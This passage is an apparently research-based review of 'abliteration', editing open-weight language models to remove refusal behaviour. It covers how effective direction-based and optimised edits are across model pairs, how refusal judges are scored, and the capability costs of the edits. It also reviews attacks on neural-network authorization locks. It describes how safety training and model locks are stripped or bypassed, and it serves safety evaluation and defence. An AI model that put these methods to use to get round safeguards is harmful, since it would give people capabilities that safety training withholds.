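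Optimised edits are closer to fine-tuning than the projection is, because in both a computer adjusts many numbers step by step to meet a goal. In an optimised edit, however, the goal concerns the model's own activations, one layer at a time, and nobody has to write example replies. These edits take longer, but the time is still manageable. For models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, Young needed a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre processor to search for a direction-based edit, and 81 minutes for an optimised one.

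### How researchers score refusal

The simplest way to count refusals is keyword matching, which searches the replies for typical refusal phrases. It can mislead, as some replies in the Arditi study showed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, concludes that keyword matching measures a reply's format rather than its content.

Many researchers therefore have another language model judge the replies. To find out how good these judges are, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,040 replies to unsafe requests and labelled each by hand. A reply counted as compliance if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request, even after a disclaimer or an apology. Everything else counted as refusal, including nonsense. About 70% of the replies were refusals by this rule.

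That imbalance makes simple percentages misleading, because a judge that called every reply a refusal would agree with about 70% of the human labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The judge that labels every reply "refusal" has p_o = p_e = 0.7, so its kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

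Keyword matching had a kappa of 0.37 with the human labels, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The HarmBench classifier, which Arditi and colleagues used for their attack success rates, reached 0.53, and WildGuard, a publicly available model for detecting refusals and unsafe content, reached 0.61. GPT-4o reached 0.79 without special training, and small language models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on some of the human labels reached about 0.81. One small model did worse than chance when asked to reason step by step, because it often refused to judge such unpleasant material.

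These figures depend heavily on which replies are judged. Joad and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.93 for WildGuard and 0.80 for keyword matching on replies to another public test set. But they compared the methods only on replies where their human annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. Half of the labels in *SORRY-Bench* were for replies to requests that the researchers had translated, encoded or reworded, and these replies were often odd.

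Human raters don't agree perfectly either. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two independent raters had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply gave meaningful help and 0.82 on whether it was a refusal. A judge that scores 0.81 may therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The raters also agreed on whether the text was coherent for 85% of replies, but their kappa was only 0.24 because nearly all of the text was coherent, which made chance agreement high. Kappa can be low for the same reason when an edited model refuses almost nothing.

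Some disagreement between judges arises because they define harm differently. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same replies from two Llama models. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story as violent, while two others treated it as parody. Other disagreements came from plain mistakes, such as when OpenAI's moderation tool, which received only the replies, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

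Half of the replies came from models attacked with specially chosen text added to the request, and half from models with the refusal direction removed. On the first half, the evaluators' agreement (kappa) with one researcher's labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. Nobody labelled the second half by hand. By all eight evaluators' scores, removing the direction worked better than adding text, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of evaluator is unlikely to reverse a difference that large, but it could easily create or hide a ten-point difference between two edited models.

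### Are newer models harder to edit?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the popular removal tool, claims that direction-based edits work on older models but tend to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones, where an optimised edit works better. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each pair an older and a newer release from the same developer. The models in four of the pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and those in the fifth were smaller.

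Every pair went through the same process. For each type of edit, a program tried a fixed number of variants and kept the one that left the fewest refusals without exceeding a limit on how far the model's first token could shift on harmless requests. Young then gave the edited models 972 harmful requests that had not been used in the search or selection, and labelled the replies with WildGuard. The table shows the percentage that each model still refused, with the older release first. The middle column averages three direction-based edits, or four for the small pair.

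| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

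The newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones after direction-based edits, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after the optimised edit. So newer models aren't uniformly harder to edit. Weidmann's account fits the OLMo pair well, because direction-based edits were much less effective on the newer release and the optimised edit was not. It doesn't fit the Mistral pair, where neither kind of edit became less effective.

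The averages hide large differences between direction-based edits. On Qwen2.5-32B, the plain projection left 47% of requests refused, while a refined edit, designed to disturb harmless behaviour less, left 4%. Removing several directions left less refusal than the plain projection on all ten models, but the refined edit, which removes only one, did better still on seven of them. This is weak evidence that several directions are unnecessary, because Young used an adapted version of the several-direction method and acknowledges that a narrower search may have weakened its results.

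The plain projection did not reduce refusals on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimised edit reduced the rate to 0.6%, so someone who tried only the plain projection might have wrongly concluded that the model's refusals were robust.

### How far to trust the differences

The searches involve chance, so repeating one can give quite a different result. Young ran every search on the small pair a second time, mainly changing the random starting point. Residual refusal changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. After the optimised edit, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but the difference was zero in the second.

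The four larger pairs had only one run each, so Young had to assume that their results would vary about as much as the small pair's. This gives a standard deviation of about 9 points for a single result and about 13 for a difference between two models. Young also tried assuming that results vary less when refusal is close to 0% or 100%. Only the OLMo pair's increase of 37 points stood out from the noise under both assumptions, with a 95% interval of 22 to 52 points under the first. So the optimised edit's apparent failure on the newer large Qwen model, for instance, may be partly due to chance.

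WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer and share some training data, which could have skewed the OLMo result. With a second judge, made by another company, the increase was 32 points instead of 37, so the shared data probably doesn't explain much of it.

Some of the other differences have little to do with editing. The newer Mistral model refused 18 percentage points more often than its predecessor before any edit and slightly less often afterwards, so the edit removed more of its refusals. In the Gemma pair, the direction-based increase came entirely from Young's own set of 200 requests for malicious code. On the 772 requests from public test sets, the newer Gemma kept 7 points less refusal than the older one. The models in each pair also differ in design and sometimes in size, so the study can't show that better safety training caused any difference.

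An attacker could also do better than the percentages in the table. Young tested eight edited versions that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than the study's best edit of the same model. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and one version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. The newer OLMo model's apparent resistance therefore applies only to particular edits under a limited search.

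Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers. Of the larger edited models' replies that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled only 75% as harmful.

Young had expected keyword matching to miss refusals that WildGuard caught. On the first 100 tokens of each reply, the two methods gave nearly the same average refusal rate for the edited models, but they differed by 7 points in either direction on a typical model. On full replies, keyword matching found more refusals than WildGuard, mostly because long, compliant answers contained warnings near the end. The kappa between the two methods fell from 0.73 on unedited models to about 0.4 on edited ones. The skewed labels can't explain the whole drop, since WildGuard and the second judge still had a kappa of 0.82 on the edited models. But both judges are language models and may make the same mistakes, and no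 one has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models' replies.

This affects the choice of edit as well as its measurement, because the search used keyword counts to choose among variants. Such a search can favour an edit that suppresses the usual refusal phrases over one that makes the model more willing to help.

### Safety training from the start

Developers can build safety into the text a model first learns from, instead of only adding refusals at the end of training. This might spread the safety training more widely through the network and make it harder to remove. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, using versions of SmolLM2, a small 1.7-billion-parameter model.

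The versions differed in their training text. One was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material, tags marking harmful content, examples of refusals, or all of these. The researchers also tested the standard SmolLM2 and three larger models from other developers. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after removing a direction from its activations, without changing the stored weights, and used ChatGPT-5 as the main judge.

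The version with all the ingredients refused most of the harmful requests both before and after the removal, and lost the fewest refusals of any safety-trained version. Adding only the tags, or only the refusals, to the rewritten text also helped. The version with rewritten text but no tags or refusals initially refused more harmful requests than any other version, but lost many of its refusals after the removal. Among the larger models, Llama-3.3 lost the most refusals, GLM-4 lost some, and Qwen3 lost none.

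The paper concludes that training on refusals alone is fragile, but the experiment doesn't directly support this. None of the safety-trained versions used refusals alone, and the one that combined them with rewritten text was among the more robust. The results are also imprecise. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

A more serious doubt is whether the researchers removed the right direction. According to the paper, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations, combined the two groups and took the direction along which the results varied most. But this removes the difference between the two averages, which the usual method uses to find the refusal direction. If the description is accurate, the direction they removed may have had little to do with refusal in some models. That could explain why the edit didn't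 weaken refusal in Qwen3, and it leaves open whether models trained with the full recipe would withstand a better-aimed edit.

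## How much of the model's other ability survives the edit?

Most edits that remove refusal lower a model's scores on standard tests only slightly, typically by less than two percentage points on average. A few lower them far more, and the quick measure that many people use to limit the damage has failed to detect some of the worst cases. Edited models can also become more optimistic, or express less doubt, in tasks that the original never refused, and standard tests don't detect these changes.

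### Why removing one direction usually costs little

When an edit removes the refusal direction, one of 4,096 dimensions, the harm to any other ability depends on how much that direction overlaps with the directions the ability uses.

Suppose the model represents a useful feature, such as "this sentence contains a negation", along a direction f of length one. Let c = r·f be the cosine between f and the refusal direction r. The edit turns f into

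f' = f − c r

and the squared length of what remains is

|f'|² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

The feature therefore loses c² of its squared length, which is 9% at a cosine of 0.3 and 49% at 0.7. A later layer that projects onto f loses the same share of its signal, because f·f' is also 1 − c².

If f pointed in a random direction, c² would average 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. For any full set of 4,096 perpendicular features, the values of c² add up to 1, so the edit removes one feature's worth of signal in total. This does little harm if the loss is spread over thousands of features, but more if most of it is concentrated in a few.

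The edit may well harm some abilities more than others, because the estimated refusal direction r can reflect topic as well as refusal, and features for caution or negation may lie closer to r than a random direction would. The edit also mixes any two features that both overlap with r. For example, if f and g are at right angles and each has a cosine of 0.3 with r, then after the edit g has a component of −0.09 along f, so a strong g also gives later layers a weak negative f signal.

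When an edit removes several perpendicular directions, the losses add up. Removing three such directions, each with a cosine of 0.3 with f, reduces the squared length of f by 27%.

The calculation gives the loss of signal, not the loss of ability. If a unit responds only when its input exceeds 1, it still responds when a 9% cut reduces an input of 2 to 1.82, but stops responding when the same cut reduces an input of 1.05 to 0.96. Only testing the edited model can show how much such effects matter.

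### How researchers measure the damage

Researchers usually test the model on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, before and after the edit. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. GSM8K has multi-step school arithmetic problems. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on length. For HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short programs, which the tester then runs.

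Benchmarks are slow. A full evaluation of one model with 7 billion parameters takes four to six hours on a single processor, according to Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*. Programs that try out many edits therefore use a quicker measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) )

Here P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token i, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If both models give every token the same probability, the divergence is 0. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a question with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.04 if the edit changes this to 80% and 20%, and about 0.37 if it changes it to 50% and 50%.

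To save time, these programs compute the divergence only for the first token of each answer and average it over about 100 harmless requests. Young treats an average below 0.1 as excellent preservation and anything above 1 as a significant shift.

### Arithmetic in the 2025 comparison

Young measured how three editing programs changed the benchmark scores of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One program searches many variants of the edit, while the other two make a single pass. Across the nine edited models, knowledge scores on MMLU fell by at most 1.6 points and common-sense scores on HellaSwag by at most 1.5. The changes in arithmetic scores on GSM8K varied much more, from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. The table shows the arithmetic changes in percentage points, along with the first-token divergence for the edits found by search.

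| Model | Unedited score | Search | Single pass A | Single pass B | Divergence after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 | 0.317 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 | 0.248 |

Young concludes that arithmetic is the ability most sensitive to these edits. One likely reason is that a problem with several steps has more chances for error, and a mistake in an early step usually ruins the final answer. Young also suggests that refusal and arithmetic may share parts of the network, but did not test this.

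The evidence that these edits generally damage arithmetic is weak, because it comes mostly from one edit of one model, Yi. A different edit slightly raised Yi's arithmetic score, so removing refusal from Yi doesn't have to damage its arithmetic. However, Young did not match the edits by how much refusal they removed, and the less damaging ones may have removed less. Each arithmetic score also has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only the two largest losses can be distinguished from noise.

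The divergences predicted the losses poorly. The edited DeepSeek model had the lowest divergence of the eight models for which Young reports a divergence, but it lost more than four points in arithmetic. Mistral's divergence was seven times as high, but the model lost almost nothing.

### Coding in the 2026 study

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports a broader test of 42 edited versions of ten models on five benchmarks. Every edit had to keep the first-token divergence at or below 0.1 during the search. The table gives the worst and best change on each benchmark.

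| Benchmark | Ability | Questions | Range of change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 1,000 | −4.7 to +2.5 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 500 | −4.0 to +1.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | −3.7 to +2.2 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 164 | −6.7 to +4.9 |
| MBPP | Coding | 500 | −13.2 to +1.6 |

Averaged over the five benchmarks, the edited models' scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and only five of the 42 models lost more than two points. Differences of one or two points are within the noise, especially on HumanEval, where a single question changes the score by 0.6 points.

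Here the largest losses were in coding, and arithmetic held up well. The two studies used different models, and most of those in the later one solved at least 85% of the arithmetic problems before the edit. If the problems were easy for a model, it may still have been able to solve them after some damage. The results don't show that arithmetic always declines first.

Young corrected four of the edits to account for rescaling in the Gemma and OLMo models, and the worst damage occurred among these four. On Gemma-4-31B, the corrected edit cut the HumanEval score from 93% to about 40% and the MBPP score by 34 points, while the arithmetic score changed by less than a point. The average loss over the five benchmarks was 21.4 points on Gemma-4-31B and 8.1 points on OLMo-2-32B.

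Both of these edits were within the limit on first-token divergence, and the one on Gemma-4-31B had a value of only 0.06. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03).

This damage can go undetected because the measure covers only the first token of a response, while a program or a long explanation has hundreds. If an edit gave each token of a program a 1% chance of a fatal error, the first token would look almost unchanged, but only 37% of 100-token programs would come out right. The harmless requests used for the measure may also require little of the ability that the edit has damaged.

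*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also measured divergence over whole answers. It took the original model's answers to 350 harmless requests and computed, for each token y, how much less likely the edited model was to produce it:

average of log p_old(y) − log p_new(y)

The divergence for the 42 edited models ranged from 0.004 to 0.279. At the top of that range, the edited model typically gave each token about three quarters of its original probability. Divergence had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in ability, so it is more useful than the first-token version, but the relationship is still loose. The model with the highest divergence lost only about two points on the benchmarks.

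An edit can remove nearly all refusals with little loss of other ability. The publicly available edits of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that left almost no refusals stayed within a point of the original models' average scores. An attacker can try many edits and keep the best one, so these results matter more for security than how the average edit performs.

The edits also made models less likely to refuse harmless requests, which many users would welcome. Unedited models refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a set of 350 harmless requests, mostly of this kind, refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The edit to the remaining model had also failed to reduce refusals of harmful requests.

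### Willingness and competence

A model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to do what someone asks. Removing refusal can give an attacker access to skills the model already has, but there is no reason to expect it to add new ones.

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, measured how removing refusals affects legitimate security work, such as classifying vulnerabilities and repairing insecure code. They tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 30 such tasks, 20 general tasks and 10 harmful requests. They removed the refusal direction from the activations while the models ran, without editing the weights.

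General ability barely changed. The average security score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of harmful requests that the models answered with some kind of procedure rose from 10% to 47%.

The models originally refused only 17% of the security tasks, so refusals could explain at most about a third of the marks they missed. Removing a random direction raised the security score to 0.47 and lowered refusals of the security tasks as much as removing the refusal direction did, but left unsafe compliance at 0.10. Removing the refusal direction therefore had its clearest specific effect on requests the models should have refused. Training the models on 240 examples of security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Some of that gain may come from practising the kind of answer that the automatic scoring rewarded.

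These numbers are rough. Across ten harmful requests put to each of three models, unsafe compliance rose from 3 of the 30 answers to 14. In a pilot with fewer tasks, removing the direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 8 to 12 points out of 100, so it's unclear whether the small gain in the main test was real, though neither test suggests a large gain.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) chose a task that safety training does block. They wanted examples of insecure code for training programs that detect vulnerabilities, so they asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite 70 safe Python samples to include SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. Twenty of the samples were long web applications and fifty were short snippets. They ran each model three times on each sample, both before and after a weight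 edit that removed several directions. The table shows the percentages before and after the edit.

| Model size | Long samples: refused | Long samples: succeeded | Short samples: refused | Short samples: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0 → 2 | 32 → 25 | 7 → 0 | 50 → 48 |
| 7 billion | 73 → 0 | 22 → 90 | 5 → 0 | 94 → 89 |
| 14 billion | 100 → 0 | 0 → 88 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 97 |

The 14-billion-parameter model went from refusing everything to succeeding nearly every time. The 3-billion model had hardly refused at all, and the edit didn't improve its results. When it failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the function. Before the edit, the 7-billion model succeeded on about 81% of the long samples it didn't refuse, close to the 90% it achieved afterwards.

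These results fit the view that the edit released an ability the models already had. Small size limited the smallest model's success, but the two larger models did about equally well on the long samples, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference between them. All three models also come from the same family.

The study by Carleo and colleagues is weaker evidence that the edit left coding ability intact. They mainly checked whether the code was valid Python, and it was in more than 93% of cases. They had no tests of whether the rewritten programs still worked, though they inspected some by hand. They also rejected any edit that failed a preliminary quality test and tried again with other settings, so the published figures describe edits already selected for low damage. The divergences they report, 1.39 to 1.57, would count as a significant shift by Young's rule of thumb, although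 the two studies may have computed them differently.

These studies suggest that anyone assessing the risk of a released model look at what it can do once it complies. A capable model that refuses often may still have a lot of dangerous ability, and it may matter little that a weak model rarely refuses.

### Changes in tasks without refusals

Benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, so they can't detect a change in how a model decides when no answer is clearly correct. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such a change in stock market predictions. In a simulated investment fund, a model read analysts' reports and a debate about a company, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. Fafuła compared the original and edited versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model on 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks, with five predictions per company each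 week. Each of the four versions made 5,400 predictions and never refused.

The edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, which makes a chance finding less likely.

Each model also had to write a short statement of the case against its own prediction. Words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma's statements and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen's. However, Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly, by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. A general loss of inhibition would not easily explain changes in opposite directions. These results are more tentative than the one on optimism, partly because Fafuła settled the list of uncertainty words only after the data were collected.

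The edited models largely kept their ability to follow instructions. Every reply had the required format, and Qwen met the other formal requirements as well as before. Gemma was a little less specific about what would change its conclusion, naming a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, down from 95%.

The optimism didn't reflect any skill at prediction either. Among the larger companies, the edited Gemma gained more than the original in weeks when the market rose and lost more in weeks when it fell. The market rose by 15.4% over the period, so total profit alone could have made the edit look like an improvement.

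One possible explanation is that the refusal direction also makes negative words more likely, so removing it would make "down" a less likely answer. Nobody has tested this. The study didn't include a random edit of similar size for comparison, so it can't show that removing refusal specifically caused the change. It also covers only one task, two models and one publisher of edited models.

Mundane problems can also easily spoil comparisons like this. The edited Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it. People who download an edited model may get other differences like this along with the edited weights.

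### How test formats can hide changes

Another limitation of multiple-choice tests is that the format itself can suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge that the model mostly refused when it could answer freely. With the usual instruction to reply with a single letter, the estimated probability of a refusal was below 1%. When the researchers kept only the sentence that assigned the model a role, the probability was between 34% and 52%. An edit that removes refusal may therefore leave a multiple-choice score unchanged while changing what the model tells a user who asks the same question in ordinary words.

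In tests with free-form answers, a fall in refusals can hide a loss of ability. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and gets 80% of the rest right, for a score of 72. If an edit stops the refusals but lowers the model's accuracy to 75%, the score rises to 75. In an extreme case from the code study, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of valid programs rose from 0% to at least 95% because it had refused to write any before the edit. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring refusals separately and comparing accuracy only on questions that both versions of the model answer.

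## Can authorization locks and ownership watermarks be removed too?

Anyone can make a chatbot both refuse and comply by sending it harmful and harmless requests, and the difference between the two sets of activations shows where to edit the weights to remove refusal. An authorization lock doesn't allow this comparison, because a thief without the key sees the network only in its locked state.

Researchers have removed or bypassed several locks, in one case using 50 labelled images. They have also defeated published watermarks without changing any of the networks' outputs. Most of this work uses small image classifiers, usually tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both have ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%.

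### Four ways to build a lock

The most thorough design scrambles every weight. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, derive a separate key k for each weight w from one secret master key, and store

w' = S(w ⊕ k)

Here w is the weight written in binary, ⊕ flips each digit of w where k has a 1, and S is a fixed public table that replaces each pattern of digits with another. For example, if w is 0110 and k is 1011, then w ⊕ k is 1101, which the table might turn into 0010. A licensed device reverses both steps whenever the network runs. The networks were as accurate as before with the right key, but did no better than guessing with 100 randomly chosen wrong keys.

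In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) present M-LOCK, which leaves the weights readable but trains the network to classify accurately only when the input contains a set pattern. M-LOCK stamps a few bright pixels on half of the training images and keeps their correct labels, and it gives the other half wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way scored 89.5% on stamped images and 10.2% on plain ones, while an ordinary network scored 89.8%.

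The choice of wrong labels affects how secure the lock is. When Ren and colleagues moved every unstamped image's label to the next one in the list, accuracy on unstamped images fell to 1.5%. This is probably the least secure choice, because a network that is right far less often than chance still carries information about the correct answer. A thief who noticed the rule could undo it by moving every answer back by one. Random wrong labels avoid this problem, but on German traffic signs, which have more than 40 classes, a network trained with them still classified about half of the unstamped signs correctly.

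The key can also go inside the network. *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes EdgePro, which randomly picks 5% of the neurons in each layer and assigns each a secret value between 0 and 1. On a licensed device, the software overwrites these neurons' activations with the secret values for every input and multiplies each layer's output by a secret scale factor. Training alternates between correct labels with the secret values in place and wrong labels without them. Across 12 image classifiers, the lock reduced accuracy for authorised users by between 0.1 and 3.3 percentage points. Without the secret values, the networks performed close to chance.

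In *AUTHNET*, Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) build a lock from neurons that the network hardly needs. They pick the least active neurons in one middle layer, then compute a key, which is a change to the image that makes those neurons respond strongly and leaves the others roughly as they were. They then retrain only the later layers, with correct labels for images that carry the key and random labels for images that don't. A VGG13 classifier scored 87.9% on CIFAR-10 before the lock was added, and afterwards scored 87.0% with the key and 23.0% without it. The lock was weaker on AlexNet, an older network, which still scored 34.8% without the key.

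### Making the key matter

A network that always has the right key during training may never come to depend on it. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, shows how this happens. The owner of a SpanKey network holds a secret grid B with m rows. For each query, a licensed device draws m random numbers, uses them to form a weighted sum of the rows, and so gets a key k. At two points in the network it then changes the activations to

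h_new = h × (1 + γ tanh k)

entry by entry, where tanh squeezes each entry of k to between −1 and 1, and γ sets the strength. The key differs every time, but always lies in the same m-dimensional space. A thief's random guess almost never does. If the activations have d entries, an average share of 1 − m/d of the guess's squared length lies outside that space, which is 98% for m = 16 and d = 768.

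Yan first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with correct keys only. It scored 90.4% with a correct key and 90.1% with a wrong one, because later layers had adapted to cancel the key's effect. Yan calls this key absorption. The most effective remedy was to train on wrong keys as well, labelling those examples with an eleventh class, "reject". The classifier then scored 90.3% with a correct key and rejected every test image when given a wrong one.

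SpanKey also works on small language models. For text generation, Yan trained GPT-2 to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary when the key is missing. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, was about 15 with the key and 42,000 without it, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

Pei, Liu and Liu (2026), in *LymphNode*, lock a finished network without retraining it. A plug-in adds a fixed pattern of noise to the most influential channels of the activations (a channel is the output of one filter in an image network). The noise stays on unless the image carries a 32-bit credential. The plug-in reads each bit from an activation y in the first layer:

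b = ⌊64 × |y|⌋ mod 2

Each bit is 1 if y multiplied by 64 and rounded down is odd, and 0 if it is even. If y is 0.30, the product is 19.2, which rounds down to 19 and gives 1. If y is 0.32, the product is 20.48, which rounds down to 20 and gives 0. A change to the image too small to see can therefore set a bit, but an ordinary image has about a one in four billion chance of matching all 32 bits. With noise in 60% of the channels, a ResNet-18 classifier scored 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with the credential and 13.6% without it.

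### What happened when researchers attacked the locks

Ren and colleagues measured M-LOCK's accuracy with and without the pattern, but did not try to remove the lock. The other five locks' designers did try to remove theirs. Some used pruning, which deletes neurons or weights that seem unimportant and might delete the lock with them. The table gives one informative result for each lock.

| Lock | Test | With key | Without key | After attack | Attack |
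|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | CIFAR-10 | As before locking | About 10% | About 10% | Fine-tuning on 10% of the training data |
| EdgePro | CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 9.5% | 22.5% | Pruning 60% of neurons |
| AuthNet | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 23.0% | 70.9% | Computing a substitute key from 10% of the training data |
| SpanKey | MNIST | 99.0% | 0.9% | 97.9% | Fine-tuning on 50 labelled images |
| LymphNode | CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 13.6% | 52.5% | Fine-tuning on 10% of the training data |

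The rows can't be used to rank the locks, because the attacks and the amounts of data differ. They also don't show how well the thief could have done by training a new network instead of stealing one. Yan gives this comparison for SpanKey. A new network trained on the same 50 images scored 64.8%, 33 points below the stolen one. With 5,000 images, a new network scored 96.9% and the stolen one 99.1%.

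Ten per cent of MNIST's training data is 6,000 images, enough to train a good digit classifier from scratch, yet fine-tuning a network scrambled by Deep-Lock on that share never did better than guessing. The scrambled weights seem to be a worse starting point than random ones, perhaps because scrambling the digits that encode a weight can make it extremely large. A thief with this much data could still train a working classifier from scratch, but the test shows that stealing the locked network would not help, which is the lock's purpose. Alam and colleagues contrast this with HPNN, an earlier lock that relies on special hardware. Fine-tuning an HPNN-locked network on the same share of data restored accuracy to 82.4% on pictures of clothing and 78.5% on CIFAR-10.

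Chen and colleagues also tried to find EdgePro's secret values by search. They used a small MNIST network and assumed that the attacker knew the method and the scale factors. When the lock had a single secret neuron, the search took between 16 seconds and 28 minutes to restore accuracy to about 98%. It could succeed with the wrong neuron. In one case the secret was the 29th neuron of a layer, set to 0.7, but setting the first neuron to 0.5 worked nearly as well. With two secret neurons, the search took more than 13 hours when the attacker knew which layers to look in, and reached the time limit of nearly 17 hours when the attacker didn't.

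Chen and colleagues infer that cracking a lock with many secret neurons would take more resources than training a new network. This may be too optimistic, because their search adjusted neurons one by one. An attacker with white-box access can compute how the error changes with each secret value and adjust them all at once, as ordinary training does with millions of weights.

AuthNet's designers tried that kind of attack on their own lock. Their attacker had labelled images but no key, and adjusted a substitute key step by step until the network classified the images correctly. The attack worked best on ResNet-50, a large network, where a substitute key made with only 2% of the training data gave 66.5% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for the real key. Using half of the training data raised the figure only to 70.3%. Cai and colleagues stress the remaining gap, but many thieves would accept a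 loss of eight points.

An attacker who has intercepted some images both with and without the key can make a rough copy of it by averaging the differences between the pairs. With 100 pairs, this raised accuracy to 42% on VGG13 and 48% on AlexNet. A refusal direction can be estimated in the same way from two averages, but copying the key requires paired images that a thief normally lacks. Adding random noise to the authorised images cut the accuracies to 29% and 43%.

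The other tests of AuthNet and EdgePro are less informative. Neither pruning nor fine-tuning ever raised AuthNet's accuracy without the key above 50%, but Cai and colleagues fine-tuned on different tasks, such as traffic signs, and then tested on CIFAR-10. A thief would more likely fine-tune on images from the task the network was stolen for. Pruning raised EdgePro's accuracy without the key to as much as 62% on MNIST, but to no more than 8% on two harder image sets, where the working networks scored 74% and 55%.

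Researchers usually test their own locks, so they have little reason to look for the best attack. The closest thing to outside tests are two attacks on passports, an older kind of lock in which the network computes some of its internal scale factors from a secret that the user supplies. Cai and colleagues froze a passport-locked ResNet-18, added one new layer at the end and trained only that layer on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 data. Accuracy without the passport reached 59.5%, compared with 16.0% for the same attack on their own lock, AuthNet. On AlexNet, the attack failed against both locks. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned a passport-locked network and got 54.9%. Both groups were comparing passports with their own locks, so neither was quite neutral.

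### Can the lock come off in one piece?

How much data a thief needs depends largely on whether the lock can be separated from the rest of the network. Ren and colleagues considered building M-LOCK from three networks: one trained normally, one trained on wrong labels, and one to look for the pattern and choose between them. They decided against it because a thief could keep the first network and delete the others. Alam and colleagues raise a similar objection to software that checks a licence key once, at the start. Attackers have well-known ways to skip such a check, and once a legitimate user has passed it, the unlocked product is in memory, where anyone can copy it.

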